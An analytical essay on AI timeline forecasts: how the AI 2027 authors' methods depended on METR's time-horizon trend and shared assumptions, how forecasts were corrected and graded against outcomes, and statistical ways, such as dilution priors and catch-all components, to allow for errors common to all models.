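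### How one curve produced agreement

Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was six weeks of work. Lifland thought an AI able to do six-month tasks at a real company would be enough, but he raised this to ten years on METR's scale, with an 80% interval that went up to 1,200 years. He raised it because METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real work, such as vague goals, and because the people METR timed were often unfamiliar with the code. In one comparison, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's software.

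Even so, both forecasters' distributions peaked around 2027. One reason is the shape they allowed the trend to take. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

which never exceeds 45 months, however large n is. These are the times for the trend alone, before any adjustment for cost or faster research:

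| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 9.9 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |

Lifland's and Jurkovic's requirements lead to dates more than two years apart if the doubling time is constant, but only eight months apart on the accelerating curve. The two forecasters agreed on 2027 partly because they both gave a lot of probability to the accelerating curve, where their main disagreement has little effect on the date.

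A computational physicist who went through the forecast's code criticised this curve because it reaches an infinite horizon on a date that doesn't depend on the starting point. If AI's horizon in early 2025 had been one second instead of 15 minutes, the curve would have reached ten years only about five months later. The critic also showed that a different accelerating curve fitted METR's data about as well and gave much later dates.

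The authors accepted several corrections and paid the critic a bounty, but they still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland argues that the chance of acceleration should change with the starting horizon, because the case for acceleration is stronger at longer horizons. He had already revised the model so that this chance rises with the horizon. This is a fair answer to the one-second example. However, the main evidence for acceleration was still a conceptual argument and a few recent data points from METR, and neither supports 10% per doubling over, say, 5%.

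### Corrections that moved both methods

Lifland's revision came in May 2025, about a month after the original forecast. Peter Johnson had suggested or inspired all the changes. Lifland and Jurkovic list how much each one moved Lifland's medians:

| Change | Time-horizon method | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Research gets harder as it advances | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Acceleration becomes likelier at longer horizons | 5 later | 1 earlier |
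| Uncertainty about how much progress comes from software | 3 later | 2 later |
| Software's starting share of progress raised from 50% to 55% | 1 earlier | 3 earlier |
| New projection of the research workforce | none | 4 later |
| New projection of computing power | none | 2 later |
| Uncertainty about the rate of acceleration | 1 later | 1 later |

The effects come from random simulations, so they don't add up exactly. Only one of the seven changes moved the two medians in opposite directions. Overall, the time-horizon median moved 18 months later, from August 2027 to February 2029, and the other moved 15 months later, from December 2028 to March 2030. The gap between them shrank only from 16 months to 13. Comparing the two methods in April would therefore not have indicated how large the correction would be.

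The authors later found a coding error in the calculation of how much AI speeds up research. They had meant the speed-up to rise smoothly from about 1.1 in early 2025 to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, the correct formula gives

1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) = 1.87

because it applies to the part of the speed-up above 1. The code applied it to the whole number:

1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1) = 3.06

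If software accounts for half of AI progress, as the model assumed, total progress at that point ran about 2.0 times as fast as in 2024 instead of 1.4 times. The error made the median about nine months too early, according to Lifland and Jurkovic's description of the benchmarks-and-gaps method. The AI Futures Project also names the bug as one reason the time-horizon method gave an earlier date than its successor, so it probably affected that method too.

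That successor is the AI Futures Model, which the group released in December 2025. With Lifland's median settings and an accelerating trend, the old time-horizon method put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model put it in December 2031. Of the five years' difference,

- about two came from a smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder arrives, including the bug and the neglect of diminishing returns
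- about one came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff
- about one came from counting the computing power that experiments need, and not only researchers' labor
- about one came from new estimates of other parameters, mostly for the time-horizon trend.

The group says these improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. Much of the change was in calculations that the two old methods shared. The 16-month gap between the two methods' April forecasts therefore greatly understated how wrong the model could be.

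None of this shows that 2031 was a better forecast than 2027. A forecast can contain several mistakes and still be close to the right date, and the group has since moved its dates earlier.

### How much METR's trend matters

The AI Futures Model replaced the two methods with a single simulation, but METR's data still determined how much effective compute an automated coder would need. The automated coder is a milestone similar to the superhuman coder but somewhat easier to reach. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that he was "quite nervous about relying so much on the METR horizon trend". When he replaced the accelerating trend in his settings with a constant doubling time, the predicted date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he then shortened the doubling time to about four months, to match recent systems, the date moved earlier, to 2030.

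METR released a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. The AI Futures Project switched to these tasks for its first update of 2026 and added results for three new systems. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

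The group had other reasons too, including the rapid growth of coding products and the confidence of some researchers at AI companies. But the two forecasters were mostly responding to the same measurements, so their revisions aren't independent evidence of faster progress.

In 2025, METR extrapolated its trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. It set its threshold for economically transformative AI at one working month, or about 167 hours. METR reasoned that an AI that could do a month's work could write large software applications, and that a month is roughly how long a new employee takes to become useful.

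METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of roughly 12 hours. Getting from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/12), or 3.8, doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days over the whole series since 2019. In March, METR changed its statistical method, which lowered its estimates for recent systems by up to 20%. The table shows the effect of a 20% cut, and of requiring 80% reliability, which METR had found reduces the horizon to about a fifth.

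| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | At 89 days each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 11.1 months | 24.5 months |
| 20% shorter (9.6 hours) | 4.1 | 12.0 months | 26.5 months |
| At 80% reliability (2.4 hours) | 6.1 | 17.9 months | 39.4 months |

A correction of 20% delays the date by one or two months. Choosing the longer doubling time delays it by more than a year, and by almost two years if the forecaster requires 80% reliability. This delay grows with the number of doublings, so it is even longer for a forecaster who thinks an automated coder needs a horizon of several years. If ten forecasters all use 89 days and the trend returns to 196 days, all ten will predict too early a date, even if they disagree about everything else.

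### Time horizons, coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reduced its dependence on METR by making three estimates of the effective compute an automated coder needs, one each from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The group gives it the most weight, mainly because the uplift an automated coder implies is easier to specify than the time horizon it needs.

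The simplest version of the uplift method subtracts 1 from the uplift and assumes that the remainder doubles at a constant rate. It subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help at all. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift required for an automated coder at 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the figure implied by the full model, adds less than four months.

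Today's uplift matters more, and estimates of it differ widely. In April, Anthropic employees' estimates had a geometric mean of 4. METR's study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With the other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 today puts the automated coder 33 months away, compared with 13 months for an uplift of 4.

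The doubling time also required judgment. Anthropic's surveys imply that the remainder doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the latest system surveyed was unusually capable for its date, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further.

These methods are more independent of each other than the two behind AI 2027. An error in METR's estimates of how long its tasks take people would affect the time-horizon method, but not what programmers report or what customers pay. So it is somewhat reassuring that the three dates are close together.

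However, all three rely on the same simulation to turn the required capability into a date. The group measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and estimates that it is rising by 15 points a year. If the revenue method puts the automated coder 20 points above today's level and the uplift method puts it 26 points above, the dates at that rate are 16 and 21 months away. If growth slows to 10 points a year, they are 24 and 31 months away. The methods still roughly agree, but their dates are eight and ten months later.

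Other assumptions in the simulation also affect all three dates. It treats progress on training data as proportional to progress on algorithms, and Lifland suspects that modelling data separately would make the dates slightly later. Halstead points out that nobody had updated the projections of computing power and staff since December, although he had come to expect more spending on AI. Accounting for that would probably make the dates earlier, so these errors may partly cancel.

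Some of the evidence also comes from a single company, Anthropic. The employee surveys were done there, and the group considered Anthropic's revenue when estimating how fast AI revenue will grow. Part of that revenue comes from Claude Code, a tool that helps programmers work faster. If Claude Code became much more useful, both the uplift and the revenue would rise. That is a good reason to use either as a measure of progress, but it also makes them poor checks on each other.

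As a fourth line of evidence, Kokotajlo compares events with the AI 2027 scenario. He estimates that they are moving at about 75% of the scenario's speed, which implies an automated coder in mid-2027. The comparison includes AI's effect on research, so it overlaps with the uplift method. It also depends on the scenario's arrival date for the coder, which was based partly on METR's trend. Kokotajlo gave the comparison little weight, moving his median only one month earlier.

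### Surveys, crowds and RAND's claim of independence

Surveys and crowd forecasts have no fixed list of inputs, because each person decides what to consider. One respondent may have studied METR's trend while another answered from general experience. Base-rate models differ most from the others because they use no measurements of AI.

| Forecast | Uses a projection of computing power | Uses METR's data | Models AI speeding up AI research |
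|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Yes | No | No |
| Davidson's takeoff model and GATE | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI 2027, time horizons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI 2027, benchmarks and gaps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| August 2026, coding uplift | Yes | Slightly | Yes |
| August 2026, revenue | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expert surveys | Depends on the respondent | Depends on the respondent | Depends on the respondent |
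| Crowd forecasts | Depends on the forecaster | Depends on the forecaster | Depends on the forecaster |
| Base rates of ambitious research | No | No | No |

Two models with a "yes" in the same column can still use different numbers. For example, Davidson's original projection had computing power growing much more slowly than the AI Futures Model does. But every model with a "yes" in the second column depends on developers' spending on chips, so if investment collapsed, the forecasts from the current versions of all these models would be too early.

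Sarma and colleagues claim that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in independent methods. The shifts are large. The median in a survey of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023, and the Metaculus forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Updated versions of the compute models give dates around 2030.

Sarma and colleagues give overlapping explanations for these shifts. They say the compute models moved because algorithms and computing power had improved faster than expected, and that prediction markets often move quickly after a major AI release. They also describe repeated surveys as a way to see how experts respond to events such as the release of GPT-3. Forecasts from all three methods shifted in response to the same few years of rapid progress. The shifts are strong evidence that this progress surprised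 people, but much weaker evidence about how much further AI has to advance.

If the errors of the three methods had a pairwise correlation of 0.6, together they would be worth about 1.4 independent methods (3/2.2). The 0.6 is only an illustration, but counting the methods as three assumes that the correlation is zero.

Elsewhere, Sarma and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that the companies spending the most on AI often make the boldest forecasts, so the forecasts and the spending reinforce each other instead of providing "independent confirmation". The same caution should apply to a European policy assessment that they call independent and cite as further evidence of convergence. By their own description, it reviewed the same evidence, and RAND published it too.

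Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of Sarma and colleagues' report. The researchers then directed revisions and checked the facts and citations. The drafts sometimes confused distinct concepts or overstated how confident a source was. The researchers watched for blind spots that the models might share and noticed no systematic bias, but shared blind spots are hard to rule out because language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The report's conclusions may still be right, but the way it was drafted is a reason to read it as a summary of existing forecasts rather than as another independent one.

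Sarma and colleagues also say that AI forecasting relies on a narrow set of methods and academic perspectives, and they recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology to challenge shared assumptions. That advice is hard to reconcile with their claim that the existing methods are independent, and the overlap in the models' inputs suggests that the methods are not fully independent.

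## Have AI forecasts been wrong together?

AI timeline models have overlapping inputs, so they are likely to err together, but only outcomes can show whether they have. No forecast of AGI or of an automated coder has resolved, so the evidence comes from shorter-term questions about benchmark scores, revenue and similar quantities. Panels of experts and superforecasters have mostly expected too little AI progress on these questions, while the AI 2027 scenario described somewhat more progress than occurred.

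### Recognising a common-cause error

One surprising outcome is weak evidence of a common-cause error, even if it surprises everyone. Ten forecasters can all reasonably give a breakthrough a 10% chance, and about one in ten such breakthroughs will still happen. The evidence becomes strong when different people or methods miss in the same direction on several questions, by more than their stated uncertainty allows.

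The questions also have to be reasonably unrelated, and questions about AI benchmarks usually aren't. A better training method can raise scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge at once. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that scores on a mathematics benchmark and a computer-use benchmark are quite correlated with scores on three benchmarks that involve coding, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying capability. If forecasters' errors on five benchmarks have a correlation of 0.6, the benchmarks count as about 1.5 independent tests under the formula for the effective number of models.

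### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, which was meant partly to find out whether they could change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of its 172 questions that have resolved. Four of them were about what AI systems could do, and the table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened:

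| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 15.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 16.1% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 31.8% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 5.5% |

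Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions. How bad their forecasts look depends on how closely the outcomes are linked. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. If one advance in AI could produce all four, the chance could be as high as each group's lowest estimate for a single outcome, 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The second case is probably closer to the truth, since three of the questions are about language models taking tests and two are about mathematics.

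Lifland wrote in July 2022 that he and other forecasters ("the crowd") had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

The tournament's forecasters expected too much progress in climate technology, so they weren't simply slow to expect technological change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both climate technology and AI, which made them more accurate about the first and less accurate about the second.

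The institute's standing panel has made similar errors since. In late 2025 it forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

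This result is weak evidence for that conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, although the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more. One reader points out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a score of 14% would have meant solving about two. The four best earlier systems had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems that some AI system could solve.

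In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median was already too low with more than seven months of the year left, and the other two were less than half an hour above METR's figure. The experts' median implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is close to METR's long-run trend, but METR's estimate for the period since 2024 was about three months.

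Some members of a panel may be right even when its median is too low. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between them and half to each person's own uncertainty. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

### An error with a known cause

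These misses don't show why the forecasts erred in that direction, but we know more about two compute models, Cotra's and Davidson's. According to a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, both models were close on spending and hardware prices but had algorithms improving by 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% growth multiplies it by 243.

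Cotra based her estimate mainly on one paper, which measured progress on AlexNet, an early image-recognition system. Later research found that the measured speed of progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy one. A few smaller errors went in the same direction. Averaging Cotra's date with Davidson's would have kept most of this error.

### Forecasts that were too fast

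The AI 2027 scenario erred in the opposite direction, at least overall. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), its authors estimate that progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Their individual results vary a lot:

- They predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
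- They expected OpenAI to be valued at $500 billion by June 2025, and it was valued at that in October.
- They predicted annualized revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, which was slightly too low. The actual figure was about $20 billion.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which the superhuman coder arrives on the scenario's schedule, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

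The 65% comes from averaging the 15 predictions by category, which the authors prefer because seven of them are about computing power. Averaging all 15 individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. In August 2026 the authors put the pace at 70–90% and used 75% as a single figure. But they had dropped some older predictions from the comparison, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so progress may not have sped up as much as the change from 65% to 75% suggests.

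One of the scenario's worst results was for how much AI speeds up AI research. Its authors overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025, and the actual speed-up reached about that estimate only by the end of the year. The AI Futures Project says the grade is arguably unfairly harsh, because the speed-up did grow substantially during the year. The mistake was mostly about the starting level, but starting from the wrong level still makes the forecast date wrong.

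The grading of AI 2027 is evidence against the scenario's dates but not against the forecast of Lifland, one of its authors. The superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 in the scenario, but Lifland's median for that milestone was 2030 when it came out. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the slightly easier automated coder would arrive in 2028, which is still earlier than his median.

### A survey between the two

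Epoch AI's analysis covers 421 people who forecast AI progress for the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the group's views were closer to those of AI 2027's authors than to the expert panel's. Some also gave 80% intervals.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
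| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

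(Epoch AI later corrected the OSWorld outcome from 66.3%, so its last figure may be out of date.)

On the five benchmarks, the 80% intervals contained the outcome 81% of the time on average, so this group doesn't seem to have shared a large error about benchmarks. But 42% of the intervals for revenue missed the outcome, and the median forecast was only about half the actual figure.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey. It gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated number explains perhaps $3 billion of the $14 billion shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold.

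One piece of news can move many forecasts past the right answer, as happened with forecasts of the best score on FrontierMath. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was around 30% below the final score among people who answered before the announcement, and around 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The overall median was almost exactly right because it combined both groups.

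### Would averaging across the groups have helped?

The evidence is clearer for shared errors within groups than for opposite errors between them. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI on the tournament's benchmarks, while AI 2027 overestimated the overall pace of progress. But when two groups answered similar questions, they often missed in the same direction. AI 2027 and the survey were both too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on revenue.

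An average can be closer to the outcome than both forecasts only if the outcome is reasonably near their midpoint, as it was for FrontierMath. In the tournament, the outcomes were outside the range between the two groups' forecasts. Using the probabilities in the first table, the average log score on the four AI questions is −2.60 for the superforecasters and −1.55 for the experts. The equal-weighted average scores −1.94, which is better than choosing one of the groups at random (−2.07) but worse than using the experts alone.

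For SWE-bench Verified, any average of the 85% and 88% forecasts would have been too high, since the actual scores were 74.5% in mid-2025 and 80.9% at the end of the year. Faults in the benchmark may explain some of this. An audit OpenAI released in February 2026 found tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59% of the 138 problems checked, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark. For revenue, AI 2027's prediction for OpenAI alone was higher than the survey's median for three companies combined. An average of the two would have been more accurate than the survey's forecast but less accurate than AI 2027's.

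Averaging looks more promising for time horizons. A typical run of the AI 2027 model at the scenario's speed reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The expert panel's median for the same date was 3.4 hours, and the geometric mean of the two is about 20 hours. If horizons doubled every 89 days after METR published the Mythos figure in May, they would also reach about 20 hours by the end of the year. With a doubling time of 196 days, they would reach only about 7 hours, and the panel's median would be closer than the average. The panel had an advantage in this comparison because it made its forecast a year after AI 2027 and had seen more data.

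Merging did remove individual errors. Over all 38 resolved questions in the tournament, the median forecast was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. But it didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, which did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

### How forecasts of arrival dates have moved

For AGI itself, we can only see how the forecasts changed. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median date for automating every occupation went from 2164 in the 2022 round to 2116 in the 2023 round, as Sarma and colleagues report, and then to 2098 in the latest one. The date for machines that do every task also moved earlier both times. Metaculus forecasters moved their dates earlier too, and by February 2026 they gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to *Situational awareness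 a two year scorecard*.

The AI Futures Project has published a more detailed history of its authors' medians for AGI:

| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

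(The last row subtracts the shift of about 1.5 years that the group announced in April.)

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart by April 2025. Both men had moved their forecasts later by November 2025, and both moved them earlier between January and April 2026. They also influenced each other. Lifland thinks he moved his forecast to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028 mainly because an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic convinced him.

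Other forecasters followed a similar path. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individuals who have made several AGI forecasts. Only one of them, Benjamin Todd, moved his date earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

These joint revisions don't have to reflect a shared error. If several people see the same strong evidence, they should all revise in the same direction, as many did after METR's new measurements. Some movement towards later dates is also automatic. If someone thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, provided it hasn't arrived already, their median date will move one year later for every year that passes without it.

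A long run of revisions in one direction is more suspicious, because a forecaster who can predict the next revision should already have made it. The surveys' dates moved earlier twice in a row, which would happen a quarter of the time if each revision were equally likely to go either way. Kokotajlo and Lifland both reversed direction, so shifting their dates by a fixed amount in one direction wouldn't have worked for long.

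*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* points out that a crowd's median can also move without anyone changing their mind, because different people may be forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel avoids this problem for one question, about how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The same 264 experts and superforecasters answered it in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026. Their opinions changed slightly, with the experts' average rising from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

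### From benchmark scores to arrival dates

The panel has underestimated benchmarks, but that is weak evidence that its median of 2050 for AGI is too late. In the survey for 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as people who expected them later. Those who expected them later did slightly better, but the difference was well within chance. Someone can correctly expect scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI to take decades, because they think high scores mean less than other people think they do. Epoch AI describes this disagreement over what scores mean as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades.

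Similarly, tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100, so the results give little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust.

The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, both groups will have made a large error in the same direction about general capability, as well as about test scores. If he hasn't, their log scores will be −0.01 and −0.09, and we won't be able to judge much from such a small difference about which group understood AI progress better.

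## How can a forecaster allow for an assumption that every model shares?

Nobody will know for years whether today's AI timeline models share a large error, so a forecaster who wants to allow for one has no outcomes to check the models against. Better weights help only if some of the models don't make the assumption, because an error that affects every model equally doesn't change their relative weights. To do more than reweight the models, the forecaster needs information from outside them, such as a probability that the assumption is false or a second set of results with the assumption changed.

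### Weights on ideas instead of models

Suppose nine models extend METR's time-horizon trend and each give a 60% chance of an automated coder by 2030, while one base-rate model gives 10%. A linear pool that weights all ten models equally gives 55%. If the forecaster instead gives each of the two approaches half the weight, and divides that half among the models that use it, the pool gives 35%. A tenth version of the trend model would raise the first figure slightly and leave the second unchanged. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) describes the same problem in nuclear physics, in a case where nine of ten models are nearly identical because they make almost the same physical assumptions.

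In Bayesian model averaging, dilution priors correct for this. They give a whole cluster of similar models a reasonable amount of probability, then divide it evenly among the members, as *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) explains.

George (2010), in *Dilution Priors*, shows how badly equal priors can go wrong without this. Suppose a regression can include or leave out each of ten variables, and the first is unrelated to the rest while the other nine are near-copies of one another. The 1,024 possible regressions fall into only four groups that really differ: those with no variables, only the first, only near-copies, or both kinds. A sensible prior gives each group a quarter of the probability. Equal priors on all 1,024 regressions give about 0.1% to the one with only the first variable and 49.9% to those with only near-copies. If only the first variable matters,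 the data have to overcome odds of 511 to 1 in favor of the near-copies, which come purely from counting.

Stacking avoids the counting problem, as *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) points out, but it needs outcomes. A dilution prior doesn't need outcomes, but someone has to decide which models belong together. George suggests an automatic rule that makes each model's prior proportional to the sum of its distances from all the others. Three equally distant models get a third each. If the third model is instead identical to the second, the priors become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The rule works less well with more than two distinct models. If one of three equally distant models appears eight times, its copies together get 47% of the prior instead of a third.

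Families of models can also overlap. Suppose models A, B and C use METR's data and model D uses revenue. A and D assume accelerating growth, while B and C assume a constant rate. D gets a weight of 1/2 if we group the models by data, but 1/4 if we group them by growth curve. Past data may not show which grouping is better. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes a comparison of equal priors with two kinds of dilution prior. All three predicted about equally well, but they led to very different conclusions about which variables mattered.

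If all the models make the assumption, they form a single family, so the forecaster has to add another family that does not make it to give weight to.

### A catch-all

A catch-all is an extra component that stands for the possibility that the shared assumption is false. The calculation comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who were concerned with scientific reports that put a tiny probability on a catastrophe. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the report's argument is sound, then

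P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

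For AI timelines, let A be the shared assumption and X the arrival of an automated coder by 2030. Suppose the combined forecast is 60% if the assumption holds, the forecaster is 70% confident in it, and the chance is 15% if it fails. The result is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 15% = 46.5%. Other judgments give other answers:

| Confidence in the assumption | 5% if it fails | 15% if it fails | 40% if it fails | 80% if it fails |
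|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54.5% | 55.5% | 58% | 62% |
| 70% | 43.5% | 46.5% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 37.5% | 50% | 70% |

All twelve results start from the same 60%, yet they run from 32.5% to 70%, so the answer rests largely on the forecaster's judgment.

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that extra uncertainty could lower a probability as easily as raise it. They reply that when the reported probability is one in a billion, practically any other value is higher, but that reply doesn't work for a forecast of 60%. In the last column of the table, the catch-all raises the forecast, as it should for someone who thinks the shared assumption is too pessimistic.

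A forecaster can make the judgments less arbitrary by splitting P(A), as Ord and colleagues do, into the chance that the background theory is adequate, the chance that the model built on it is adequate, and the chance that the calculations are correct. They call a theory or model adequate if it is accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's physics can qualify. An AI forecaster might be 85% confident that capabilities will keep rising with effective compute, 85% confident in the model that turns this into a date, and 97% confident that the code has no serious mistake. Multiplying these gives 70%. Even the 97% needs some thought, because Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in roughly 88% of spreadsheets in real use, although many of those errors would be too small to matter.

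When the models share the assumption that a trend will continue, a forecaster can use the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. One way to make this exact is to give a trend that has lasted T years a T/(T + t) chance of lasting another t years. METR's series begins in 2019, so the formula gives its trend about a 70% chance of lasting three more years and a 41% chance of lasting ten. A catch-all should therefore have a larger share in a forecast for 2036 than in one for 2029.

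The forecaster can also consider separately the ways in which the assumption might fail. For example, the 30% chance of failure might consist of a 20% chance that investment collapses and a 10% chance that a new research direction makes past trends irrelevant. If the chance of a coder by 2030 is 5% in the first case and 35% in the second, the weighted average is the 15% used above. If the new direction is very promising and the forecaster raises the 35% to 80%, the average becomes 30% and the combined forecast becomes 51%.

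A catch-all often changes the tail of the forecast more than the middle. If the models give a 90% chance of arrival by 2040 and the catch-all gives 40%, including the catch-all raises the combined chance of a later date from 10% to 25%.

Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that everything has failed. This is their answer to some people who find the problem hopeless because any argument could be flawed, including the one behind the catch-all. If two models each have a 30% chance of resting on a serious mistake, and the mistakes are independent, both models fail 9% of the time. But if 20 of each model's 30 percentage points come from a premise they share, both fail 21% of the time, so the second model removes much less of the doubt.

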